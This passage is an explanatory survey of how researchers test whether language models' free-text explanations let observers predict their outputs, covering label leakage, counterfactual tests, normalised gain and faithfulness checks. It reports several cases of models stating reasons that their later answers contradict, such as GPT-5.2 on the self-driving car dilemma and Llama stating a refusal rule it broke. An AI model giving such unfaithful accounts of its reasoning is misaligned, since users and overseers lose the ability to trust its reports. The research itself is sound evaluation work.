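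The test also needs a baseline that leaks the answer without explaining it. With neutral labels, this can be the class name. If the observer sees an explanation of the same item it has to predict, the baseline can be a sentence such as "the answer is garage". For questions about a passage, comparisons with a random sentence and with another model's reasoning show how much of the gain comes from the passage or the task. A real explanation that doesn't beat such a baseline may still contain a good reason, but its score isn't evidence that it does.

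Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers, favouring the more capable ones and reporting the results for each. It is best to choose the observers before seeing any scores. Each should also be tested with only the task description, because that score shows how often the observer matches the task model without any information about that model. When there is a choice of dataset, Poché and colleagues suggest new or difficult tasks that an observer can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

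The observer should have the same input as the task model, or explanations may get credit for supplying text the observer lacks. Twenty predictions are too few for one comparison, since a single changed answer moves the score by five percentage points. Poché and colleagues advise using enough different samples for stable estimates and reporting the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.

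## Asking the observer to predict outputs on changed inputs

Label leakage is a problem because the observer predicts the same output that the explanation describes. Researchers can reduce it by asking the observer to predict the model's output on a different input. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. The observer then predicts the model's answer about penguins. Even if the explanation ended with "so the answer is yes", it would not give away the new answer, because the observer would still have to work out what it implies for penguins. An observer who relies on the explanation will predict "yes" again. If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer about the model, although it supported a correct answer about eagles.

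The eagle example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who say they were the first to test free-text explanations this way. (Yanda Chen led this work, and Hanjie Chen led the work on REV.) Besides avoiding leakage, the team wanted to save people from reading an explanation of every output. This only works if an explanation tells the reader something about cases they haven't seen.

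### When leakage returns

Changing the input does little to protect against label leakage if the task model usually gives the same answer as it did to the original. An observer can then predict most of the new answers by copying the original one, so an explanation that reveals the original answer also reveals most of the new ones.

Showing the original answer in both conditions, with and without the explanation, removes the advantage of revealing it. But an explanation can still earn credit by encouraging the observer to copy. Take the explanation "The answer is clearly yes, and small details wouldn't change it", and suppose that 80 of 100 changed inputs keep the original answer. These numbers are invented:

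| Correct predictions | Answer stays the same (80) | Answer changes (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| With the explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Always copying the original answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The explanation gives no reason, yet the observer's accuracy rises by 12 points. The observer also becomes much worse at predicting when the task model's answer changes, and those cases show what the answer depends on. Researchers should therefore report how often the answer changed, score changed and unchanged answers separately, and include an observer that always copies the original answer.

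### Precision and generality

The procedure of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Ask the task model a question and save its answer and explanation.
2. Have language models write related questions that the explanation seems to answer.
3. Have the observer decide whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each new question. Drop the questions for which they don't.
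4. Put the remaining questions to the task model.
5. Compare its answers with the observer's predictions.

Observers can disagree about what an explanation implies. One model gave the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would compare turtles with sharks, while others pointed out that the explanation gave no lifespan for either. Chen and colleagues therefore told observers to judge what the explanation logically implied. Observers had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and could use ordinary knowledge to fill gaps. For example, they could infer from "omnivores can use chopsticks" that the model would say pigs can use them, because people know that pigs are omnivores, but they could not infer anything about chopsticks from "omnivores can eat meat".

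Two scores summarise the result:

- Precision = correct predictions / questions kept
- Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of kept questions

Here is an invented example with two explanations of why eagles can fly. Explanation A is "All birds can fly", and explanation B is "Birds can fly if their wings are large enough for their weight."

| New question | Prediction from A | Prediction from B | Model's answer |
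|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can bats fly? | None | None | Yes |

Neither explanation covers bats, so the last question is not counted. A's precision is 2/4, or 50%, and B's is 4/4, or 100%. Both explanations support the same answer about eagles, but an observer who copied that answer would do as well as one who followed A.

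Chen and colleagues tried three measures of similarity to calculate generality. The simplest divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair in the example, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for both explanations. On StrategyQA, the same set of questions had a generality of 66.2% when similarity was measured by shared words, but 29.6% when it was measured by sentence meaning.

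### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA and on Stanford Human Preference, where the model sees two replies to a post and has to pick the one people preferred. The table gives precision in per cent. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Explanation | StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | StrategyQA, GPT-4 | Preference, GPT-3.5 | Preference, GPT-4 |
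|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 77.3 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 76.8 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise in every comparison. The order of explanation and answer made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected reasoning to reveal more when the answer depended on it. Their test could detect bad explanations. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%.

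The preference figures are less reliable. People were the observers on StrategyQA, but GPT-4 replaced them on the preference task because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Both levels of agreement were low, at 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both task models are now several generations old, and the most durable finding is that an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision. Annotators rated how convincing each explanation was, and Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with precision across four explanations for the same input, two from each model. The correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. This explanation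 is sensible and factually sound, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no.

Some of the weak correlation must come from noise, since each StrategyQA explanation's precision was estimated from only about six questions. But the plausibility ratings weren't meaningless, because two annotators' ratings correlated at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the explanations more precise. Precision also didn't follow generality (the correlations were all below 0.05) or task difficulty. The models were right more often on StrategyQA than on the preference task, but their StrategyQA explanations were less precise.

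Precision isn't compared with how well observers predict without the explanation, so an observer who already knows that penguins can't fly could predict all the answers about birds unaided. Each explanation also gets its own set of questions, and observers on StrategyQA dropped more than 40% of them. An explanation that implies answers only to near-copies of the original question can therefore score very high on precision, and only a low generality score would reveal the problem.

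### When the output is a whole text

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points, such as "mention the key event", because an observer can't be expected to predict a news summary word for word. They kept a new article only if it contained something corresponding to each point. Precision was the share of points that appeared in the model's summary of that article.

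They applied the same idea to medical advice, with one set of points for the patient's details and another for the suggested actions. Students judged GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in both tasks. For news, precision was 0.81 when the explanation came before the summary and 0.89 when it came after. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. In a larger comparison, GPT-4 Turbo did the judging:

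| Task model | News, explained before | News, explained after | Medical, explained before | Medical, explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain answers that depend on knowledge. Small details can also change medical advice. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but the advice could change completely if they mention a new caffeine supplement.

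The comparison favours news, however. The prompt required the models to keep their explanations abstract and not reveal the article's topic or details. This prevents leakage, but it encourages advice that fits almost any summary. Even without reading an explanation, most people would expect a summary to mention the key event, and the study has no baseline to measure that expectation. Errors in the procedure also affect the medical scores. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained all the necessary details.

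### How much people and models gain

Hong and Roth measured how well observers predicted answers without explanations, as a baseline. With explanations, their model observers gained roughly 15 or 30 points on StrategyQA, depending on the observer, but people gained hardly anything. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions of each of seven types, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer, then after seeing it.

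| How the question changed | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause that alters an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or strength adjusted ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
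| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Hong and Roth call the last four types pragmatic perturbations because these alter what a question assumes, emphasises or leaves unsaid. The overall accuracy gain of two points is small enough to be chance, but the explanations raised participants' confidence considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant reasoned that because an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case of a persuasive detail turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

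Part of the gap between people and models comes from the scoring. People had to choose yes or no, but the model observers could reply that they couldn't guess, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and questions written by GPT-4, the weaker observer's accuracy rose from 47.6% without the explanation to 80.7% with it, but it also attempted 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. On the questions it attempted, it was right 84.3% of the time without the explanation and 88.2% with it. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

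That gain is still much larger than people's. On the questions both answered, the model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for human observers.

### Normalising the gain

A gain of ten points means more when the observer starts at 80% than when it starts at 50%, because less room remains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

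Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so NSG was 9.55/27.50, or 34.7%. On net, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

The 18 task models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records, which Mayne and colleagues turned into descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers, each with a yes-or-no question. The changed inputs were other real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids absurd combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The observers were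 five language models, which always received the task model's original answer.

NSG was positive on average for every task model, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

Normalising doesn't make different observers fully comparable. Qwen3-32B gained 11.9 points from a baseline of 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.8 points from a baseline of 79.4%. Their normalised gains were about 34% and 23%, which is a smaller relative difference.

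Some explanations also cannot reach a score of 1, because some task models answer the same question differently each time. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* warns against drawing firm conclusions about explanations from single outputs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by repeatedly asking two models every changed question. An observer that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most frequent answer would have an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91.0% and the measured value was 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

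### Copying and misleading explanations

The observers' errors show how leakage may have returned. Without explanations, they often predicted a change when the task model's answer had stayed the same. Explanations reduced these errors by about a third to a half. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias in the observers. But an explanation could have the same effect simply by strengthening the case for the original answer, as in the invented "clearly yes" example.

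Their figures allow a rough check. The overall gain averages the gains on answers that stayed the same and answers that changed. Since the gain on unchanged answers was above average, the gain on changed answers must have been below average, and may have been negative. The last column gives the point at which the gain on changed answers would be zero.

| Observer | Gain on unchanged answers | Overall gain | Explanations hurt on changed answers if the share of changes was below |
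|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 | 11.9 | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.2 | 10.9 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.4 | 11.3 | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.8 | 5.2 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 | 4.8 | 11% |

When records differ in only one or two features, it is quite possible that fewer than a third of the answers change. The positive results for the first four observers could then combine a large gain from copying with a smaller loss on the answers that do change.

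Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the original NSG, so most of the gain came from information that another model could supply. The model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to self-knowledge.

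Another of their experiments hid the original question and answer from the baseline observer. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed the largest gain, although its explanations had been the least useful in the main test. This gain came from ordinary label leakage, since the model almost always gave the same answer within a dataset and an observer who learned one answer could predict its answer to the changed input well.

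The study also counts "highly misleading" explanations, after which all five observers predicted wrongly. The rate was 5.8% to 8.8% for the proprietary models and about 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

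This rate doesn't measure how often explanations cause errors. The five observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, and some task models would have answered differently on another attempt. The rate also excludes explanations that misled only four of the five observers. A better measure would be the share of correct predictions that became wrong after the observer read the explanation.

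### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues called the precision of GPT-4's explanations low, while Mayne and colleagues present a positive case. Yet their observers were about equally accurate when they had an explanation, at 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and 70% to 82% on the later datasets. The verdicts differ mainly because Chen and colleagues compared this accuracy with perfection and Mayne and colleagues compared it with a baseline. The studies also differ in other ways:

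| Study | Changed inputs | Baseline without explanation | If the observer can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions written to fit the explanation | No | The item drops out |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Texts written to fit the explanation | No | The item drops out |
| Hong and Roth | Questions written or edited without the explanation | Yes | Models score zero; people must guess |
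| Mayne and colleagues | Similar real records | Yes | The observer must choose |

The people in Hong and Roth's study did no better with explanations than without them on questions written by language models. The models were told to write questions whose answers would follow from the original answer, but they weren't shown the explanation, so it may have had little relevance to the questions. Chen and colleagues' questions have the opposite bias, since the explanation determines which ones stay in the test.

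The type of task probably also matters. Patient records all have the same features, so an explanation that stresses chest pain can apply to many patients, while an explanation about pork in Morocco helps with few other StrategyQA questions. The normalised gain also fell as the records became less similar. When Mayne and colleagues adapted their test to written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

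By the same formula, human observers in Hong and Roth's study had an NSG of about 5%, from (63.4 − 61.4)/(100 − 61.4). Mayne and colleagues tested no people, so their larger gains don't yet show that explanations help users predict a model.

The studies disagree on which kind of explanation works best. Reasoning before the answer and justification after it did about equally well on StrategyQA, but reasoning was better for news summaries in the larger comparison and worse for medical advice. For Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations written for the user helped more than the full reasoning, which was over five times as long. Observers may have struggled to find the relevant part of the reasoning.

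### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

If predictions reveal a mismatch between what a model says it does and what it does, training can change either the description or the behavior to reduce the mismatch. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request from that category. Before this training, the model said it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes, but it wrote an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers.

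Their method rewards the model when its response follows its stated rule. The judges are copies of the model told to apply different ethical theories, so they are likely to disagree when a rule is vague. Explanation training changes the rules to fit the responses, behaviour training changes the responses to fit the rules, and mixed training changes both. Hase and colleagues had to add a penalty for leakage to their joint training in 2020, but here the model writes its rule without seeing its response to the request.

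Pres and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside observer. In one test, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rule. In another, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to its rule, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them. They also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

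| Training | NSG on borderline requests | Refused when its rule implied refusal | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | Somewhat less than 15% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |

After explanation training, the observer is still predicting the outputs of largely the same model, so most of the improvement must come from better rules. The training included a constraint to limit changes in behaviour, but the fall in harmful responses suggests that behaviour still changed somewhat.

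An experiment with simulated coin flips gives a cleaner result because it needs no judges. The model had learned to produce heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, but to state the bias of only half of them. Explanation training then rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips, using 40 of the other coins. For ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the biases the model stated and those in its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit.

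Behaviour training changes the test, because the observer has to predict a different model. If a model refused every request and its explanation was that it always refuses, it would get a perfect NSG, unless the observer had already guessed this. The explanation would be true, but only because training had removed any behaviour that was difficult to explain. Pres and colleagues anticipated this and added a reward for engaging with requests, along with some ordinary training. Even so, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10% after behaviour training. The negative NSG suggests that the model hadn't become simple enough for the observer to predict it from its vague rules.

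Vague rules can also satisfy the training objective. In early attempts, the model often gave "be safe" as its principle in every situation, which fits almost any response. Exposing such rules requires training examples of both refusal and compliance. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that the researchers couldn't train precise rules for refusal. Testing has the same problem when changing the input almost never changes the answer.

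To find out what has improved, a researcher could save the explanations and responses from before and after training and test all four combinations. If the new explanations predict the old responses better than the old explanations did, the explanations have improved. If the old explanations predict the new responses better than they predict the old responses, the model's behaviour has moved closer to what those explanations describe. Each combination should be compared with how well an observer predicts the same responses without the explanation, because a change in behaviour can make the model easier to predict even for someone who hasn't read one.

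## What a high or low score says about faithfulness

A high simulatability score shows that an explanation helped an observer predict the task model's output. To conclude that the explanation is faithful, we need an argument with three steps:

1. The observer predicts the output more accurately with the explanation than without it.
2. The improvement comes from the reasons in the explanation, and not from a leaked label.
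3. Those reasons are the ones that led the model to its output.

The input-only baseline tests step 1. LAS and RORA are attempts to test step 2. No simulatability score tests step 3, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether an explanation is true.

### The case for simulatability

Hase and colleagues argue that a central reason people explain their behaviour is to help others understand their reasoning. They add that someone who understands a model's reasoning should be able to predict what it does, so successful prediction is evidence of understanding. In their terms, LAS helps to identify explanations that "support model behavior", whereas similarity to a human explanation indicates only plausibility.

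*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often evaluate faithfulness and plausibility together, and that a test of faithfulness should not depend on how convincing an explanation is. Simulatability comes closer to this than ratings do, because it measures how well an observer predicts the model's output, not what someone thinks of the explanation. In the LAS study, for example, crowd ratings tended to rise with label leakage. But a simulatability score still depends on whether the observer believes the explanation. An observer who dismisses a true but strange explanation will predict no better than without it, and one who believes a false explanation may still predict correctly.

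Step 3 also depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. As *From Plausible to Actionable* quotes it, two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". This fails, for example, when a program decides whether a number is even by dividing it by two and checking for a remainder, but explains that it looks at the last digit. An observer who follows this explanation will predict the output correctly for every number, although the program never examines the last digit. The explanation is good enough for someone who only needs the outputs, but it would mislead someone trying to fix an error in the division.

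The assumption can also fail when predictions differ. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so different predictions don't prove that two models work differently.

### A false explanation that predicts well

A hypothetical classifier for natural language inference outputs "contradiction" if and only if the hypothesis contains the word "not". The premise is that a man in a chef's hat sits on a bench outside a restaurant. The hypothesis is that the man is not working. Most readers would choose "neutral", because he may be on a break. The classifier outputs "contradiction" and explains, "A man in a chef's hat is at work."

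An observer who reads this sensible reason might switch from neutral to contradiction, a gain of +1. The explanation probably doesn't leak the label, since without the hypothesis it would fit "entailment" at least as well as "contradiction". It gets full credit in the non-leaking group of LAS, even though it omits the word "not", the only thing that affected the classifier's prediction.

A larger sample of similar items or a more capable observer wouldn't reveal the problem. The researcher needs inputs on which the stated reason and the real cause lead to different outputs, such as these new hypotheses for the same premise:

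| Hypothesis | Label if the classifier judged by meaning, as it claims | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| The man is not working. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The man has the day off. | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The man is not indoors. | Entailment | Contradiction |

A well-chosen change to the premise can also test whether the explanation is faithful. Replacing the chef's hat with a nurse's uniform would reveal nothing, because the stated reason and the word "not" both still lead to contradiction. If the man wore swimming trunks instead, the stated reason would no longer apply, but the output would stay the same.

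Two recent methods make such comparisons systematically. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether a language model's explanation mentions the input concepts that most affect its answer. In the chef example, this would show that the explanation leaves out the most influential word. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) alters the input to test the features an explanation cites, and records whether the output changes. The results depend on the intervention, since stronger changes produced higher necessity scores. As the paper acknowledges, the scores also do not recover the model's internal computations, so they would not catch the program that wrongly describes how it recognises even numbers.

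### A true explanation that doesn't help

Now imagine a classifier that ignores meaning altogether. It counts the letters in the premise, divides by three and uses the remainder to choose the label. Its explanation states this rule in full:

| Premise | Letters | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran | 9 | 0 | Neutral |
| The dog runs | 10 | 1 | Entailment |
| A dog runs | 8 | 2 | Contradiction |

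The explanation is accurate and complete, and it doesn't reveal the output unless the observer also has the premise. But a small language model such as T5-Base probably couldn't count the letters reliably, and a person with hundreds of items to judge might not try. Both would keep predicting from the meaning of the sentences, so the gain would be close to zero, even though a short program that applied the rule would predict every output.

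A researcher can expose this problem by using an observer that can apply the stated rule, or by testing the rule directly, for example by adding one letter to the premise and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. It also helps to check first that the observer can use explanations of a known mechanism, as Mills and colleagues did with GPT-4.

A true explanation can make predictions worse. Suppose mislabeled training data has taught a classifier to output "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis name different animals. If it truthfully explains an output with "A cat is not a dog", most observers will switch their prediction to "contradiction". The score is negative because they reasonably assume that the classifier uses this fact sensibly. Testing it on pairs with other animals would show that it does use the difference between animals, but to predict "entailment".

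Hong and Roth, following Chen and colleagues, treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor, which could otherwise be any black-box model, must be a person or a language model. On this view, the letter-counting explanation can be faithful even though T5 can't use it. This view fits the evidence that scores change with the observer, and it explains why a low score may reflect the observer's limits.

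The view is less convincing for high scores. If an explanation were faithful whenever some predictor could succeed with it, the chef's explanation would be faithful for that one item, since any observer who accepted it would predict "contradiction". The view is stronger when the observer has to predict outputs for many changed inputs, because the chef's explanation would eventually lead to errors. Even then, the false explanation of the program for even numbers would pass, which is acceptable only if we care about a model's behaviour and not about how it works.

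### An explanation of an obvious output

Suppose the premise is that a woman is playing a violin and the hypothesis is that she is playing an instrument. The classifier outputs "entailment" because it has learned that a violin is an instrument, and it gives this as its explanation. The explanation is faithful, but the observer already predicted entailment from the input, so the gain is zero. An empty explanation, or a false one about the number of words in the premise, would also score zero if it didn't change the observer's prediction.

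Real evaluations have this problem whenever the observer is good at the task. When Hong and Roth added supporting facts to StrategyQA questions, their stronger observer predicted 62.7% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

Scoring only the items that the observer got wrong without the explanation would make even random explanations appear useful, because on those items an explanation can only help or make no difference. It is better to report the input-only accuracy and then test the stated reason on new inputs. For example, if the woman were playing a video game instead of a violin, the output should no longer be "entailment". This check doesn't need an observer, so it works however obvious the original output was.

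### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

So far, each constructed explanation has been either true or false. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a yes-or-no standard unrealistic for real models. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and propose judging faithfulness on a "grayscale" instead, so that an interpretation could be useful without being faithful everywhere.

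For example, a classifier might compare meanings on 95% of sentence pairs and rely on the word "not" for the rest. Under a strict standard, its explanation that it compares meanings would be unfaithful. Under a graded standard, the explanation could get credit for being usually right, and a careful evaluation could identify the pairs where it fails. Those pairs may matter a great deal to someone who uses the classifier on text with many negations.

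A simulatability score depends partly on the observer and the baseline, so it doesn't directly measure how faithful an explanation is. A gain of ten points doesn't mean that an explanation is 10% faithful, or that it is faithful for one item in ten.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view but adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that produce the same result even after researchers randomise a model's weights. Such a result can't explain anything about what the model learned. A similar check for free text would test whether one model's explanations predict a second model's outputs as well as they predict its own. If they do, they may be good explanations of the task, but they contain little that is specific to the first model. This would complement Mayne and colleagues' experiment,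 which replaced explanations with ones from other models.

### Two tests inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for evidence inside the task model. They took T5-Base models that generate a label and an explanation together, and tested whether the processes behind the two outputs are associated. They measured explanation quality with RQ.

**Robustness equivalence** tests whether noise affects the label and the explanation similarly:

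1. Add random noise to the numerical representation (embedding) of each word in the input. The network is already trained and doesn't change.
2. Record how many labels change and how far accuracy falls.
3. Measure the quality of the explanations generated from the same noisy inputs.
4. Increase the noise and repeat.

If noise degrades the explanations while the labels stay stable, or the reverse, the processes that produce them can't be strongly associated. If both degrade at about the same level of noise, the model passes the test.

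On version 1.0 of CoS-E, accuracy fell most sharply when the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and RQ was lowest at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept the answer "have fun" up to a variance of 15, and its explanations varied in wording but still supported that answer. At 20, both the answer and the explanation became unusable. Wiegreffe and colleagues reached similar conclusions for version 1.11 and e-SNLI.

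As the noise increases, RQ falls and then rises back towards zero, because once the explanations become gibberish, the observer can ignore them and predict from the question alone. The researchers therefore treated explanations with more noise than at the lowest point as unstable, even where their scores had improved.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that the label and the explanation are closely connected, because both depend on the same noisy representation of the input. Suppose the network had learned to answer the question and translate it into French. Heavy noise would probably ruin both at similar noise levels, but the translation wouldn't explain the answer. Failing the test is more informative, although a model could also fail because a whole sentence is harder to produce than a single label.

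**Feature importance agreement** tests whether the same parts of the input matter to both outputs:

1. For each word or word piece in the input, calculate how much a tiny change in its embedding would affect the model's scores for the label. Do the same for the words of the explanation. This produces two rankings of the input words.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in one ranking.
3. Retrain the model on the masked training data and evaluate it on masked test data.
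4. Compare the damage with that from masking the same share of random words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first tested each ranking of words on the output it was made for. Masking the words that mattered most to the label reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, and the corresponding check for explanations also succeeded. They then tested each ranking on the other output. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered most to the label. Masking the words that mattered to the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

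The masking test is more specific than the noise test because it identifies words that matter to both outputs. But random masking is a weak baseline. Many words in a question contribute little to any task, so two unrelated tasks could both depend on the few informative ones. Retraining is another problem, because the original model determines which words to mask, but the drop in performance appears in a new model trained without them. The result shows that the masked words are useful for learning both tasks, but it doesn't establish that the original model used them in the same way for both.

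### Why association is necessary but not sufficient

If unrelated processes produce a label and its explanation, the explanation can describe the reason for the label only by luck. Faithfulness therefore requires some association between the two, but they can be closely associated even when the explanation is false.

Suppose the "not" classifier is a single network that generates both its labels and its explanations. When it detects "not", it predicts "contradiction", then generates an explanation from something in the premise that would justify that label, such as the chef's hat. Noise that hides "not" will change the label, and the explanation will change to justify the new one. Masking "not" will also affect both outputs. The network could therefore pass both tests, although its explanation never mentions the word that determined the label.

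The tests can show that a label and an explanation have a common cause, but not that the explanation correctly describes that cause. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude only that their T5 models pass "a necessary sanity check" and have the potential to produce faithful explanations.

More recent language models don't necessarily show the same agreement. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared how importance is distributed across the input for a model's answers and for its explanations. They found that the features behind an answer often differ from those the explanation emphasises. Comparing whole distributions is a stricter test than checking whether the important words for one output affect the other more than random words do, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

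*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) raises the in-principle objection that an explanation can't reflect a model's prediction process, "accurately or otherwise", if the model can't draw on information about that process when writing it. Self-explanations would then have no more authority than any other output.

The argument depends on whether the model lacks this information. A language model uses the same weights to answer and to explain, and its internal representations of the question can influence both. The two association tests check for this kind of shared information, which makes an accurate report possible but doesn't guarantee one. The objection is strongest against treating an explanation as true just because the model produced it.

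### Whether an explanation determines the output

An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Researchers call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the output. For highlighted words, the classical test keeps those words and deletes the rest of the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from DeYoung and colleagues:

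Sufficiency score = model's score for its original label on the full input − its score for that label on the highlighted words alone

A smaller difference is better. If the model gives its label a score of 0.92 on the full input and 0.88 on the highlighted words alone, the difference is 0.04, so those words preserve almost all of the label's score.

Free-text explanations don't fit this test because they aren't a subset of the input. One alternative is to check the model's output on other inputs to which the same explanation would apply. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) does this for explanations that state a checkable property of the input. It defines sufficiency as how often other inputs with that property, drawn from a chosen distribution, get the same output from the model as the original input.

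*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to arbitrary explanations and proves that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on which inputs are likely. If the model's output varies among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another.

Suppose the "not" classifier's explanation is that the hypothesis denies something the premise shows. In a dataset where 95% of such hypotheses contain "not", the classifier outputs "contradiction" for 95% of them, and the explanation seems nearly sufficient. If someone rewrites the hypotheses so that only 20% contain "not", the figure falls to 20%, even though the classifier and the explanation haven't changed.

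A researcher therefore has to choose a distribution. Nguyen and colleagues use the one that the language model itself produces when given the explanation, which they describe as the model's beliefs about possible inputs. Their metric, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), works as Nguyen and colleagues set out in their conference slides:

1. The model produces an output for the original input.
2. The model explains that output.
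3. Given the explanation, the model writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model produces outputs for the alternative inputs.
5. The researchers compare these outputs with the original one, using the model's probabilities for each possible output.

In one illustration, a model flags a card transaction as fraud and explains that the amount is high and the location is far from the cardholder's home. The model then writes several other transactions that fit this description. If it flags them all, the explanation is sufficient by the model's own standard. If it approves one, such as a large hotel bill abroad, something missing from the explanation, perhaps the type of merchant, must have contributed to the original decision.

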